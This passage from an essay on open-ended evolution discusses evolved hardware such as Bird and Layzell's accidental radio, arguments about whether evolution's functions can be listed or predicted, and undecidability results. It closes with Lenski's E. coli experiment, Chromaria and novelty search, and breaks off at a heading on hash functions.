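Other circuits had high scores but did not oscillate stably. On an oscilloscope, their output was a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts, and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, and that the waves were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial and led to an open switch, whose resistance of at least 100 million ohms let the circuit respond to very weak signals. The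 output voltage of many of these circuits also rose when somebody's hand came near.

The room affected the experiments in other ways too. In earlier work, Layzell found circuits that stopped when he unplugged the oscilloscope measuring them, because they were using it as a path to zero volts. Some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again after the computer reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. Apparently that order produced some initial condition they needed, such as a stored charge.

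Nobody predicted the radio receivers. Whether anyone had described them in advance depends on how detailed the description must be, as with Tierra's parasites. Bird and Layzell knew what a radio was, but their fitness function did not include one, and they had not considered that radio waves might affect the experiment. They had deliberately rewarded strong output of any kind, so with hindsight an amplifier that picked up some outside signal was a natural result.

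### Where the extra possibilities come from

Taylor cites the evolved radio when he discusses how evolution can go beyond a fixed set of possibilities. He argues that the standard Darwinian processes, even if organisms can modify them, account only for exploratory novelty, which fits the current model. Expansive and transformational novelty also raise the questions of where the additional possibilities come from and how evolution reaches them.

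His answer to the first is that in physical systems the possibilities were always there. The laws of physics allowed circuit tracks to receive radio waves before Layzell built his motherboard, and the evolution of the receivers did not change those laws. It showed that the model was deficient, because a description with only transistors, switches and intended connections cannot represent the receivers. The observer therefore has to expand the model.

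A simulation contains only the physics that its designer wrote. Bird and Layzell argue that this makes it practically impossible to simulate the evolution of a truly new sensor. The programmer has to specify how each stimulus affects each simulated component, and leaves out whatever seems irrelevant to keep the computation manageable. The evolving circuit can then use only the stimuli that the programmer included.

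Layzell's circuit worked in simulation once the oscilloscope was included as a simple resistance. The physics was easy to model, but only someone who already suspected that the oscilloscope affected the circuit would have thought to include it.

Simulated hardware can also produce surprising designs. *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) describes an oscillator that Thompson had evolved in a simulation of 100 logic gates, each with a delay of about a nanosecond. It oscillated at 4 kHz, about 100,000 times more slowly than its parts, because two fast oscillations at almost the same frequency drifted in and out of step and created a slow beat. The analysis could be complete because the simulation contained only gates and delays. Nobody had to specify the beat, which arose entirely from the properties given to those gates.

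The difference between the two kinds of result matches a distinction drawn by Peter Cariani. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003) compares it to spelling, with some adaptive systems making new words from a fixed alphabet and others adding letters to it. The Khepera, a small research robot, has 16 light and infrared sensors with 1,024 possible readings each, and two wheels with 81 speed settings each. One Khepera learned to judge by size alone whether an object was too heavy to pick up, which was a new combination of existing readings, but it could not have added a new sense, such as smell.

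Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had constructed what they considered a new sensor. In 1958, Gordon Pask passed current between electrodes in a dish of iron sulphate solution. Thin threads of iron grew along the paths of strongest current and dissolved elsewhere. Pask rewarded the system with extra current when it responded to sound, but he did not specify what structure it should grow. In about half a day, it grew one that could distinguish tones of 50 and 100 Hz. He also grew threads that responded to magnetism and acidity.

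### How evolution reaches them

Taylor's second question matters because physics allows a great many things that no evolving population will ever find. He describes two routes.

One route to novelty depends on components with several properties. A part that spread because of one property may have another that becomes useful later, which biologists call exaptation. Bird and Layzell give the example of a bone that supported the gills of early fish, later propped up the jaw, and eventually became part of the mammalian ear. If the second property belongs to a different domain, such as electricity instead of mechanics, Taylor calls the part a "transdomain bridge" and the novelty transformational. If both properties are in the same domain, as when one enzyme can speed up two chemical reactions, he calls the novelty expansive. He accepts that this classification depends on how the observer divides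 the world into domains.

The copper tracks on Layzell's board are a clear example of such a bridge. They were meant to conduct current between components, but like any piece of metal, they also respond to radio waves. Every circuit therefore had an aerial from the beginning. Evolution needed only a configuration that connected the aerial to an amplifier and a fitness function that rewarded the result.

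The other route is through combinations that do more than the sum of their parts. Batteries in series only add their voltages together, which Taylor calls additive composition. Computer instructions can compose non-additively, because in a particular order they can form an algorithm that none of them performs alone. Amino acids in a protein can do the same. One arrangement forms part of rhodopsin, which responds to light and so brings in a new domain. Additive composition can also make something new possible, since a higher voltage may allow other reactions.

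Thompson's circuit also took this second route, since no single cell can tell a slow tone from a fast one. Non-additive composition is also easy to program. Horiguchi and Sayama's Structural Cellular Hash Chemistry (2026) is an extreme example, because a patch's score has no evident relation to the scores of its parts. However, the score only determines which patch gets copied, so the model has endless new combinations but no second domain for a patch to enter.

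According to Taylor, most evolving programs lack components with many properties, and those that come closest are simulations of bodies moving in a physical environment. There, a limb that evolved for walking might also be able to push an object if the program models collisions. The programmer doesn't need to foresee the pushing, only to write general rules that allow it. The physical effects in a simulated world are fixed, but organisms may find uses for them that nobody anticipated, so Bird and Layzell's conclusion is too strong if it is extended from sensors to functions.

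### The argument that no law entails the evolution of life

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues think that the problem goes deeper than an incomplete model. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, argue that nobody could ever complete the list of functions that evolution might produce. Their argument has four main steps:

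1. A law of physics determines how a system changes only within a phase space that scientists have fixed beforehand. The phase space is the set of all values that the relevant quantities can take. Scientists also need the boundary conditions, such as the edges of a billiard table.
2. In evolution, the relevant quantities include the functions of an organism's parts, and the boundary conditions are the niches in which organisms live.
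3. Nobody can state all possible functions and niches beforehand, and no algorithm can list them.
4. Therefore nobody can write equations of motion for the biosphere, or solve them, and no law entails how it evolves.

Longo and colleagues define a function as what a part does to keep the whole organism going. The heart's function is to pump blood, and its other effects, such as the sound of its beat, are side effects. A side effect can become a function if circumstances change. Their main example is the swim bladder, which lets a fish float at a constant depth. On their account, it evolved from the lungs of lungfish after water got into some of the lungs, leaving a sac holding both air and water.

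Longo and colleagues ask whether anyone could name all the side effects of the human body that might become functions in the next three million years. They answer no, because nobody can name all the environments in which people might live, know that the list was complete, or say which features would matter. We therefore do not know "what 'can' happen", let alone what will. The swim bladder also created a place where a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live. It made the evolution of such a worm possible without causing it, a relation they call enablement.

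Without a list of possible functions, it is also harder to assign probabilities to them. A gambler can calculate the odds for a die because it has six symmetrical faces. Physicists can even deal with a gas in which the number of molecules varies, because they know what kind of thing a new molecule is. The phase spaces of physics can be infinite and still have a short description because they have symmetries. Longo and colleagues find no such symmetry among functions, so they see no rule that would generate the whole set or assign probabilities to its members.

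Their decisive claim is that the kinds of quantity needed to describe evolution keep changing. They accept that physics can explain how an existing heart works, and their argument does not rest only on the enormous number of possibilities. The universe could not have tried every protein of 200 amino acids, but they point out that glass also never passes through all its possible states, and physicists can still describe those states within a fixed phase space.

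### Unlisted uses are still physical

Taylor's account suggests the reply that the list of functions can grow without enlarging the space of physical states. When copper tracks act as an aerial, ordinary electromagnetism describes the physical states of the tracks, the radio waves and the current. A sufficiently detailed physical description would include those states whether or not anyone had thought of a radio. The same would be true of a lung with water in it.

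Longo and colleagues anticipate this and reply that a description of molecules does not identify functions, because selection acts on whole organisms in their surroundings. This is a good reason for biologists to study functions as well as molecules, but it does not support the conclusion that no law entails the outcome. If the physical laws fix what every molecule does, they also fix which functions evolve, even if they contain no word for "function".

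Computer programs show that a law can entail uses that nobody listed in advance. If someone reruns Tierra with the same random numbers, its rules determine every event, including the first parasite. Yet Ray had not listed "running a neighbour's copying procedure" among the uses of his instructions. Longo and colleagues would probably answer that a computer's state space is given in advance, unlike life's. But people can fail to list the functions in both cases, so step 3 does not distinguish them.

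Longo and colleagues also appeal to quantum physics, because some mutations result from events that no law determines. This is a more direct reason to deny that the course of evolution was fixed. However, it applies equally to an electronic counter that clicks at random when atoms decay, and nobody thinks that the counter has functions that can't be listed in advance. Quantum theory also gives probabilities for such events.

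The claim that no algorithm can list the uses also needs care. A program can print every possible string of letters in order of length, and the printout would eventually include every use that someone could describe in English. Most of it would be nonsense, and nobody could tell which of the remaining sentences described uses that would ever help an organism. Longo and colleagues add that describing new functions may require words with new meanings, so even a true sentence on the printout might mean nothing to us yet. This serious difficulty lies in recognising the uses rather than listing them. To turn it into a mathematical limit, someone would have to prove that no program can recognise them, which is a question about undecidability. The 2012 paper offers strong examples and an analogy with physics, but no such proof.

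### Can a machine find a new use?

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman extended the argument to machines in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). They use the term "affordance" for an opportunity or obstacle that something presents to an agent with a goal. They argue that because nobody can list all the uses of an object, no algorithm can handle them, and a machine that runs on algorithms cannot discover new affordances as organisms do. They conclude that artificial general intelligence is out of reach for current algorithm-based methods, and that truly open-ended evolution requires organisms.

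One of their examples is a robot that has to open coconuts and has only an engine block, which it has been using as a paperweight. The robot might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. But they argue that the robot would have no reason to look for those properties unless a programmer had already told it they were relevant.

The evolved radio is a problem for this view. The genetic algorithm that produced it was an ordinary program, with no list of uses for copper tracks and nothing to indicate that radio waves were relevant. It tried configurations and kept those that scored well. A coconut-opening robot could work the same way, trying many actions and repeating those that cracked the shell. It would need a way to detect success, but not a description of sharpness.

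Roli and colleagues could reply in two ways. First, they could say that the program did not find the new use by itself, because it relied heavily on the physical board. This is true, and it limits their argument to programs that have no contact with the outside world. Robots have such contact, even though most have fixed sensors. Second, they could say that Layzell chose the goal, whereas an organism's goals arise from its need to stay alive. This difference is real, but it concerns where goals come from, and a system can discover a new way to reach a goal that someone else set.

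Even programs without a body can access things their designers did not write. Taylor suggests connecting an evolving system to the internet, where simulated stock traders, for example, might discover new sources of data and use them to make better trades. The designer would still decide how the traders read data, so their alphabet would remain fixed in Cariani's terms, but the designer would not decide what the data contained or what it turned out to be useful for. Such a system would be more like Layzell's laboratory than like a closed simulation, though Taylor presents it only as a possibility.

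### Predicting without a list

Even if step 3 is correct and a complete list of functions is impossible, people might still be able to predict something about which functions evolve.

In Layzell's experiment, half of the runs reached the target frequency. Someone planning to repeat it on the same equipment could reasonably expect about half of the new runs to succeed, even without knowing how any of the circuits would work. A prediction needs only a set of categories that covers every possible outcome, as the six faces of the gambler's die do. Here the categories are "oscillates within 1 per cent of 25 kHz" and "does not", which cover even circuits that work by mechanisms nobody has imagined.

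People can also predict a particular function without a complete list of the functions that might evolve. Longo and colleagues mention that octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved very similar eyes, each with a lens that focuses an image, and take this as evidence that evolution is not simply random. A biologist who knew about one case would have some reason to expect similar eyes in other animals that live in the light and need to see detail.

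A model can likewise fail to represent a new organ and still correctly predict, for example, how much food the population will need. This holds even if, as *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* argues, every model of an open-ended system eventually becomes incomplete.

Conversely, even a complete list of possibilities is not enough for prediction. Thompson had one, in a sense, because the 1,800 bits define every configuration that could appear on his chip, but he could not use it to predict which configuration would win or what it would do at 43°C.

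The argument limits only how detailed a prediction can be. A prediction can cover all outcomes by grouping the unimagined ones under "something else", but it then doesn't describe them or what they might make possible next. Bird and Layzell could not have inferred a radio from a success rate of one half. After the experiment, they did predict in general terms that evolution without the usual design rules may exploit any physical property that affects a circuit's behaviour.

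Designers can act on such a prediction without knowing which property it will be. Thompson proposed testing every candidate circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit relying on the peculiarities of one chip would score badly. He warned that this was not certain to work, since no set of tests can include every combination of conditions. A circuit could still come to depend on something all ten chips had in common, such as the room they were in.

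## What can be proved about predicting an evolving system

Longo and colleagues gave no mathematical proof of a limit on prediction, but mathematicians have proved such limits for computer programs. The implications of these proofs for an evolving system depend mainly on whether its memory is limited.

### A finite program must repeat itself

A deterministic program whose complete state fits into n bits has at most 2^n possible states, so within 2^n steps it must return to a state it has already been in. The same state always leads to the same next state, so from then on the program repeats the same sequence of states. Most simulations of evolution are deterministic in this sense, because their mutations come from a pseudorandom number generator whose state is included in the n bits.

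A program with 20 bits of memory has 1,048,576 states. At a million steps a second, it must start repeating itself within about a second, and anyone who has recorded its history up to that point knows everything it will ever do. A program with 300 bits has about 2 × 10^90 states, far more than the roughly 4 × 10^35 steps that a machine running at 10^18 steps a second would have completed since the Big Bang. Yet 300 bits is very little memory, less than the 512 bits of a single program in the soups of Agüera y Arcas and colleagues.

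Neither program is open-ended in theory, since both must eventually stop producing anything new. Banzhaf and colleagues call a system "effectively" open-ended at a given time if the population at its highest level is still large enough for further expansive or transformational novelty. By this standard, they consider the biosphere and human technology effectively open-ended for expansive novelty, because the two could reach only a tiny fraction of the interesting states within the age of the universe. They leave open whether either can still produce new levels of organisation from the Earth's finite resources.

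The recurrence bound limits only how long novelty can last. A large number of possible states does not make a system open-ended, as the 100-bit string program showed, or hard to predict. A 300-bit counter that starts at zero and adds one at each step visits all 2 × 10^90 states before it repeats, but it never does anything new in kind, and its state at step t is t written in binary.

### Passing the bound with help from outside

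Part of a system can go on longer without repeating itself if its surroundings keep changing what it does. Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, built two definitions on this fact. They divide a system into an "organism" and an "environment", and compare the organism with what it could have done in isolation:

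- Unbounded evolution: the organism's sequence of states, or of rules, takes longer to repeat than an isolated organism of the same size possibly could. For an organism of w two-valued cells, that means more than 2^w steps.
- Innovation: no isolated organism of that size could produce the same sequence of states, whatever fixed rule it followed and whatever state it started from.

Adams and colleagues require both unbounded evolution and innovation for open-ended evolution. A small section of a larger system with one fixed rule might exceed its own bound only because patterns keep entering across its edges, and the innovation requirement excludes such cases.

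They tested the definitions on elementary cellular automata. Each is a ring of cells with the value 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, and a rule gives an output for each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Normally the rule never changes, but Adams and colleagues let the organism's rule change in three ways:

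- State-dependent: at each step, the program checks how often each three-cell combination occurs in the organism and in the environment. If a combination occurs in the organism at least as often, relative to size, the program flips the rule's output for it. In one example, only 101 met this condition, and flipping its output turned Rule 30 into Rule 62.
- Environment-driven: the environment has eight cells, and their values become the eight outputs of the organism's rule.
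- Random: each output flips with a probability of one half at every step.

The table gives the percentage of sampled runs that met both definitions.

| Width of organism | State-dependent, environment of equal width | State-dependent, environment 2.5 times as wide | Environment-driven | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 28.14 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 5 | 3.41 | 8.64 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 7 | 1.06 | 5.34 | 0.7 | 0.0005 |

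At a width of eight, neither the environment-driven nor the random mechanism produced any successes. Adams and colleagues concluded that only state-dependence works at larger scales, because widening the environment produces more successes without changing the mechanism. The environment-driven organism can use only eight cells, one for each output of its rule.

The evidence for this conclusion is limited. A seven-cell organism has a bound of 128 steps, so it counts as "unbounded" if it takes longer than that to repeat. With the widest environment, the share of successes also fell as the organism grew, though more slowly than under the other mechanisms. The whole system is still finite, so it must eventually repeat. If the organism and environment have seven cells each, the cells and the current rule together occupy 22 bits, which limits the system to about 4.2 million steps before it repeats.

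Innovation in this sense is also easy to achieve. More than 99 per cent of runs with the environment-driven and random mechanisms showed it, since an organism whose rule keeps changing will usually do something that no single rule could produce. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the share would probably fall if they compared the organism with a wider range of fixed rules. Their definitions don't mention inheritance, selection or adaptation, because they use "evolution" broadly, as physicists do, to mean change over time.

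### Outcomes that only a simulation reveals

A program can also be hard to predict long before it repeats. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) defined a large-scale outcome as weakly emergent if it follows from the system's starting state and small-scale rules but can be derived only by simulating the system.

The state of the counter is not weakly emergent, because writing t in binary is a shortcut. The position of a lone glider in the Game of Life is not weakly emergent either, because we can calculate that the glider will be a million cells further along its diagonal after four million updates. But nobody knows a comparable shortcut for predicting what a large grid with a random starting pattern will contain after four million updates.

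Weak emergence does not fade as observers get used to a result, unlike the surprise in the test by Ronald and colleagues. However, it is hard to establish, because failing to find a shortcut does not prove that none exists. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports a related objection from Wilson and others, who think the definition describes only what people can know about the systems, although Bedau meant it to describe the systems themselves.

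Weak emergence doesn't rule out prediction, because a simulation is a way of predicting. Someone with a copy of the program, its starting state and a faster computer can run ahead of the original and see exactly what it will do. Someone who doesn't know the starting state can run many copies and count how often each outcome occurs. For example, the 40 per cent takeover rate in the soups of Agüera y Arcas and colleagues is a reasonable forecast for another run, even though nobody could have calculated it from the language alone.

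### Whether a kind will ever appear

Simulation is less useful for determining whether something will *ever* happen. A system with unlimited memory may never repeat itself, so an observer who has watched it for a billion steps without seeing a certain kind of organism cannot conclude that it will never appear.

Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. The classic example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that it is undecidable. Suppose that a program H could always give the right answer. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would finish when given its own text, and does the opposite. If D were given its own text, it would finish exactly when H predicted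 that it would not. H would be wrong about D, so no such H can exist.

Anyone can turn a halting question into a question about evolution:

1. Choose a program P and ask whether it will finish.
2. Build an evolving system with unlimited memory, in which organisms reproduce and mutate but can never acquire a certain instruction by themselves.
3. Reserve a protected part of the memory that runs P, one step per generation.
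4. If P finishes, add an organism that contains the instruction.

Organisms with the instruction will appear if and only if P halts. No method can predict, for every such system, whether a given kind of organism will ever appear, because that method would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) uses a similar construction, in which a system becomes adapted to its environment only when some other program halts.

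The system in these four steps is contrived, but the Game of Life needs no special compartment for P, because a Turing machine built in it can run any program if the grid is unlimited.

This result differs from the argument that nobody can list all functions, because here the designer has described the new kind in advance and can write a recogniser that detects it as soon as it appears. There is still no general method for predicting whether that kind will ever appear.

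Some cases are still predictable despite this result. If P just prints a word and stops, anyone can see that the new organism will appear. Whether the organism will appear within any fixed number of steps, such as a million, is also always decidable, because someone can run the system for that many steps and check.

### Must an open-ended system be unpredictable?

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues wanted a stronger result. The construction above shows that some evolving systems defeat prediction, and they set out to prove that every system with a demanding kind of open-endedness must do so. Their main theorem rests on four assumptions:

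- The system is deterministic and computable, with a complete finite description of its rule and starting state. It has infinitely many possible states and never repeats itself.
- The environment is computable too, though it may change over time.
- The system is adapted at a given time if some program, no longer than a fixed number of bits, can work out the environment from the system's state at that time. This happens infinitely often.
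- The adapted states show "strong" open-ended evolution, which means that their complexity keeps rising and never falls back too far.

The choice of complexity measure is crucial. A common one is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. By that measure, a program that prints every string in order would produce ever greater complexity. Random strings would score highest, because no program much shorter than a random string can print it.

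Hernández-Orozco and colleagues therefore use measures that give random strings a low score. One of them, sophistication, splits a near-shortest description of a string into a program that captures the structure and data that supplies the rest, and counts only the length of the program. A million zeros and a million coin tosses both have low sophistication because each needs only a short program, although the zeros need very little data and the coin tosses need a million bits. The theorem also covers two related measures, coarse sophistication and busy beaver logical depth.

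It states that, under these assumptions, no algorithm can calculate when the adapted states occur. A corollary is that no algorithm can produce even an infinite part of the list of those times.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an algorithm could take any number i and return the time of the i-th adapted state. Combined with the system's own rule, which turns that time into the state, the algorithm would form one fixed program that produces every adapted state from its number. For infinitely many values of i, the program together with i would be close to the shortest possible description of the state. The sophistication of those states could therefore exceed the length of the program only by a term that grows as log log i, which is about 5 when i is a billion. Complexity would keep falling back to almost the same level, which the fourth assumption rules out.

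The theorem describes what strong open-ended evolution would imply but does not prove that any system has it. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues work out only one example, a deterministic version of mathematician Gregory Chaitin's model in which programs evolve to name larger and larger numbers. Applying its rule would require solving the halting problem, so no computer could run it.

There is also a more general reason to doubt that a system people could run would meet all four assumptions. If both the system and its environment are computable, an algorithm can run the system and try every program up to the fixed length on each state, in parallel because some programs never finish. The algorithm records a state as adapted whenever one of the programs outputs the environment. It would eventually find every adapted state, which the corollary forbids. A computable system in a computable environment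 could therefore show strong open-ended evolution only in some selection of its adapted states.

### Random Boolean networks

This theorem led López-Díaz and colleagues to look for mechanisms that might promote open-endedness. They used random Boolean networks, a simple model of how genes switch one another on and off. Each network had 100 nodes that could be on or off, and a randomly chosen rule determined each node's next state from the states of a few others. Without outside disturbance, such a network must eventually settle into a cycle of states, which biologists often compare to a cell type.

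The researchers added several kinds of uncertainty. Some networks occasionally switched to another complete set of rules. In others, individual rules mutated, contained contradictions, or let a node switch on only if some or all of certain other nodes were on. Another variant combined random outputs with pairs of nodes that copied each other.

They scored each run with the formula

Ω(T) = (1/T²) · Σ dⱼkⱼ

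where T is the number of steps observed, kⱼ is the length of the j-th recurring cycle and dⱼ is the time that the network spends in that recurrent episode. Suppose that a network enters a ten-state cycle after 1,000 steps and stays there until step 1,000,000. Its score is 999,000 × 10 / 10^12, or about 0.00001. Pure noise also scores close to zero, because it produces new states without staying among them. High scores require long cycles in which the network spends much of its time.

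López-Díaz and colleagues ran 1,000 networks for a million steps at each of several levels of connectivity, and reported the best-scoring settings for each mechanism. When all nodes updated together, the highest scores came from switching between sets of rules in sparsely connected networks and from the "some or all" conditions in densely connected ones. When they made the wiring more uneven and updated random groups of nodes, the advantage of switching almost disappeared, but the "some or all" conditions still did well at high connectivity. Networks with fixed rules scored close to zero throughout, and constantly mutating rules also did poorly.

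These results suggest that the type of uncertainty matters and that its effect depends on the network's wiring and timing. But they do not test the theorem, which concerns deterministic systems with infinitely many states. The modified networks are random and have only 2^100 states each. López-Díaz and colleagues show that Ω(T) cannot exceed 2^100/T, so every network's score approaches zero as the run gets longer. They present the score as a sign of recurring novelty within a limited period, not as a complete test of open-endedness. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) later proposed a definition that requires an open-ended system to be able to rebuild its own space of possibilities, which a network with a fixed set of nodes cannot do.

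### Forecasts for a limited time

Designers seldom need to know what a system will do forever. They may only want to know whether something will happen in the next million steps, or how likely it is, and none of these proofs rules out answering either question. Lenski's bacteria, the first section's example of continuing gains in fitness, show both how well such a forecast can work and what it leaves out.

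The experiment began in 1988 with 12 populations of *E. coli*. Every day, researchers transfer a hundredth of each population to a fresh flask with a small amount of glucose. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations. Lenski reported in 2017 that the populations had passed 67,000 generations.

Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, examined the first 50,000 generations. They measured fitness relative to the ancestor, whose fitness is 1 by definition, and compared two curves, each with two adjustable constants, a and b. After t generations, the hyperbola gives a fitness of 1 + at/(t + b), which can never exceed 1 + a. The power law gives (bt + 1)^a, which has no upper limit.

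Besides fitting the data better, the power law could predict later data. When the researchers fitted it to only the first 20,000 generations, it accurately predicted the next 30,000, National Geographic reported. At 6.6 generations a day, that is about 12 years of evolution predicted from the first eight. According to *Endless Adaptations*, a post on the LTEE's website, the power law was much more accurate than the hyperbola in this test. The researchers already had the later data but did not use them to fit the curve, so the test is good evidence that someone could have made the forecast at generation 20,000.

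Such a forecast does not depend on knowing why the gains slow down. Wiser and colleagues derived the power law from competition between beneficial mutations in different bacteria and from the smaller benefit each mutation brings to bacteria that are already well adapted. But *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014), which analysed the same experiment, found that the slowing curve alone does little to distinguish between rival explanations, including some in which mutations don't affect one another's benefits. Forecasts from AI scaling trends also extend a measured curve.

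The curve also does not predict how the bacteria will become fitter. By generation 31,500, bacteria in one of the 12 populations had evolved the ability to grow on the citrate in their flasks, which *E. coli* normally cannot do when oxygen is present. This happened during the 30,000 generations for which the curve predicted fitness so well, but no one could have predicted it from the curve's two constants.

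Microbiologists could easily have described this ability in advance, because they use its absence to help identify the species. At generation 20,000, they could also have made a rough statistical forecast. None of the 12 populations had evolved the ability by then, in a combined 240,000 generations. If the chance per generation had been constant and higher than about 1 in 80,000, the probability of at least one case by then would have been more than 95 per cent. At a rate of 1 in 80,000, the 12 populations would produce 4.5 cases on average over the next 30,000 generations. The data were therefore compatible with an expected number anywhere from zero to four or five over that period.

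Even this wide range depends on the chance being constant. Earlier mutations can make a later one useful, as they did for EQU in Avida, and the chance then changes as the population evolves. The calculation also requires that someone thought of growth on citrate and checked for it.

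## Selecting for new kinds without describing them

A fitness function rewards only what serves a goal its designers have chosen, so designers who use one to encourage new kinds of organism also depend on what someone has already thought of. Banzhaf and colleagues count such a function as a shortcut. Other researchers have tried to replace the goal with something that favours new kinds without describing them: a minimal requirement for reproduction, a score for being different, a formula that can score anything, or neural networks trained on images or text.

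### A minimal requirement in Chromaria

A minimal criterion is a condition that an individual must meet to reproduce at all, with no ranking among those that meet it. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, made it one of four conditions that they think open-ended evolution requires:

1. Individuals must meet a minimal criterion that is hard enough to keep them from becoming trivial, and the first individual must already meet it.
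2. New individuals create new ways of meeting the criterion.
3. Individuals decide for themselves how and where to interact with the world.
4. The size and complexity of the phenotype have no limit in principle.

Soros and Stanley leave open whether the four conditions are enough. Conditions 2 and 3 follow from the limits of a designer's foresight. Nobody could write a series of tasks that stays rich forever, so the organisms have to supply the opportunities, as trees did for giraffes. A designer who wrote a program to choose each organism's interactions would have to anticipate opportunities that did not yet exist. They also leave out any ranking, because nobody knows beforehand which discoveries will lead to others, and a score might eliminate the ones that would.

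They built a simulated world, Chromaria, to test the conditions. Each creature is a coloured shape steered by a neural network. It starts at the centre of a white world with coloured borders and senses the colours beneath and in front of it. It has 200 time steps to "plant" itself somewhere that matches its own colours. The program sorts the pixels of the body and the sensed area into eight colours, then adds up the differences between the proportions of each colour in the two. The creature succeeds if the total is less than 1.

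Suppose a creature is half magenta and half blue, and the ground is 60 per cent magenta, 20 per cent blue and 20 per cent white. The differences are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 0.6, so the creature can plant there. It then joins a queue of up to 100 parents, which reproduce in turn. Chromaria meets Condition 2 because the creature's body stays in the world permanently, and later creatures can match its colours instead of those of the border.

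To remove that condition, Soros and Stanley stopped the creatures from sensing one another. They compared ten runs with this change to ten normal ones, half in a world with magenta and blue borders and half in one with cyan and blue borders. After 50,000 reproductions, the population had spread and diversified in every normal run and in none of the altered ones. The creatures' positions varied more in the normal runs, by a factor of about 2.5 in the magenta world and 3.4 in the cyan one.

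Part of this difference follows from the set-up, because creatures that cannot sense one another have fewer places to plant. The normal runs still show that evolution found and used the additional places. In the magenta world, a ring of mostly black creatures typically formed around the centre. No such creatures were present at the start, and nobody had described this outcome in advance. Soros and Stanley say that nobody could necessarily have predicted such consistent results from the start, although anyone who has seen several runs could now reasonably expect the ring in the next.

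In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (2016), Soros, Cheney and Stanley tested Condition 1. They varied how closely a creature had to match the ground to reproduce, and in some runs let every creature reproduce. Each run lasted 350,000 reproductions. Every 250 reproductions, they sorted the parents into 216 bins by body colour and counted the separate clusters of neighbouring bins.

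| Required match | Runs | Bins filled during a run | Average number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | 1.3 |
| 87.5% (as in 2014) | 20 | 178.5 | 2.2 |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | 8.6 |
| No criterion | 10 | 216 | 12.2 |

Under the strictest criterion, the world hardly changed. The most varied behaviour appeared at 75 per cent, where the requirement was probably very weak. The original paper treats the total as a number out of 8, so a limit of 1 corresponds to 87.5 per cent. If the other settings scale in the same way, 75 per cent means a limit of 2. Two sets of proportions differ by 2 only if they have no colour in common, so a creature had to do little more than move away from its starting point and plant on ground that shared some colour with it.

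Without a criterion, the creatures in every run eventually stopped trying to plant, although any attempt would have succeeded. This supports the claim that an ability decays when reproduction doesn't depend on it, which is narrower than Soros and colleagues' conclusion that open-ended evolution needs a minimal criterion. Creatures that never tried to plant left no visible body, so the world looked frozen even though they were still reproducing. Their colours had filled every bin, but their behaviour stagnated. Neither paper tested Condition 3 or Condition 4.

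The designers of Chromaria described one task and left open how to perform it. They also had to choose how strict to be, and they learned the useful range only after trying several settings.

### Rewarding difference

A minimal criterion prevents some kinds of decline but doesn't push a population towards anything new. Novelty search does, by rewarding individuals for behaving differently from the others. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced it in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008). They wanted to apply the dynamics of open-ended evolution to difficult practical problems, where a fitness function can be deceptive. For example, if maze robots are scored by their straight-line distance to the exit, evolution may favour robots that drive into a dead end next to the exit over those that start on the long route around.

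The method is an ordinary evolutionary algorithm with a different score. The designer first decides how to describe behaviour as numbers. In the maze, this is usually the robot's final position. The program compares each robot with the rest of the population and with an archive of earlier behaviours. Its novelty score is

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k behaviours closest to x. With k = 2, a robot whose nearest neighbours finished 1 and 2 metres away scores 1.5. One that stops in an empty corridor, 6 and 8 metres from its nearest neighbours, scores 7, even if the corridor leads away from the exit. Once more robots reach that corridor, the score for stopping there falls, and the reward shifts to places that few have reached.

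*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) reported that novelty search did significantly better than a search that rewarded progress towards the goal, both in mazes and in teaching a two-legged robot to walk. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) ran novelty search 50 times on each of several mazes. Within 300 generations, it solved the medium maze in 49 runs and the hard maze in 48. It solved an extremely hard maze in at most 24 runs, even with 1,000 generations. The researchers tried values of k, the number of nearest neighbours used to measure novelty, from 5 to 30 and kept the one that solved each maze most often, so they used knowledge of the goal to tune a search that does not itself use the goal.

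Choosing how to describe behaviour is more important. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) calls it the most challenging part of the method. Describing a robot's behaviour by its final position works well in a maze because the robot must visit new places to find the exit. But a robot that reaches a familiar place in a new way gets no credit. The choice also limits how long novelty can last, because robots in a closed maze eventually finish in every place they can reach.

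Lehman and Stanley found in 2010 that novelty search also worked poorly when robots could leave the maze, because there were endless new places to wander outside. They therefore let only robots that stayed inside compete for novelty. The minimal criterion came from this restriction. Soros and Stanley later used novelty search to find the first creatures that could plant in Chromaria.

### Scoring anything with a hash function

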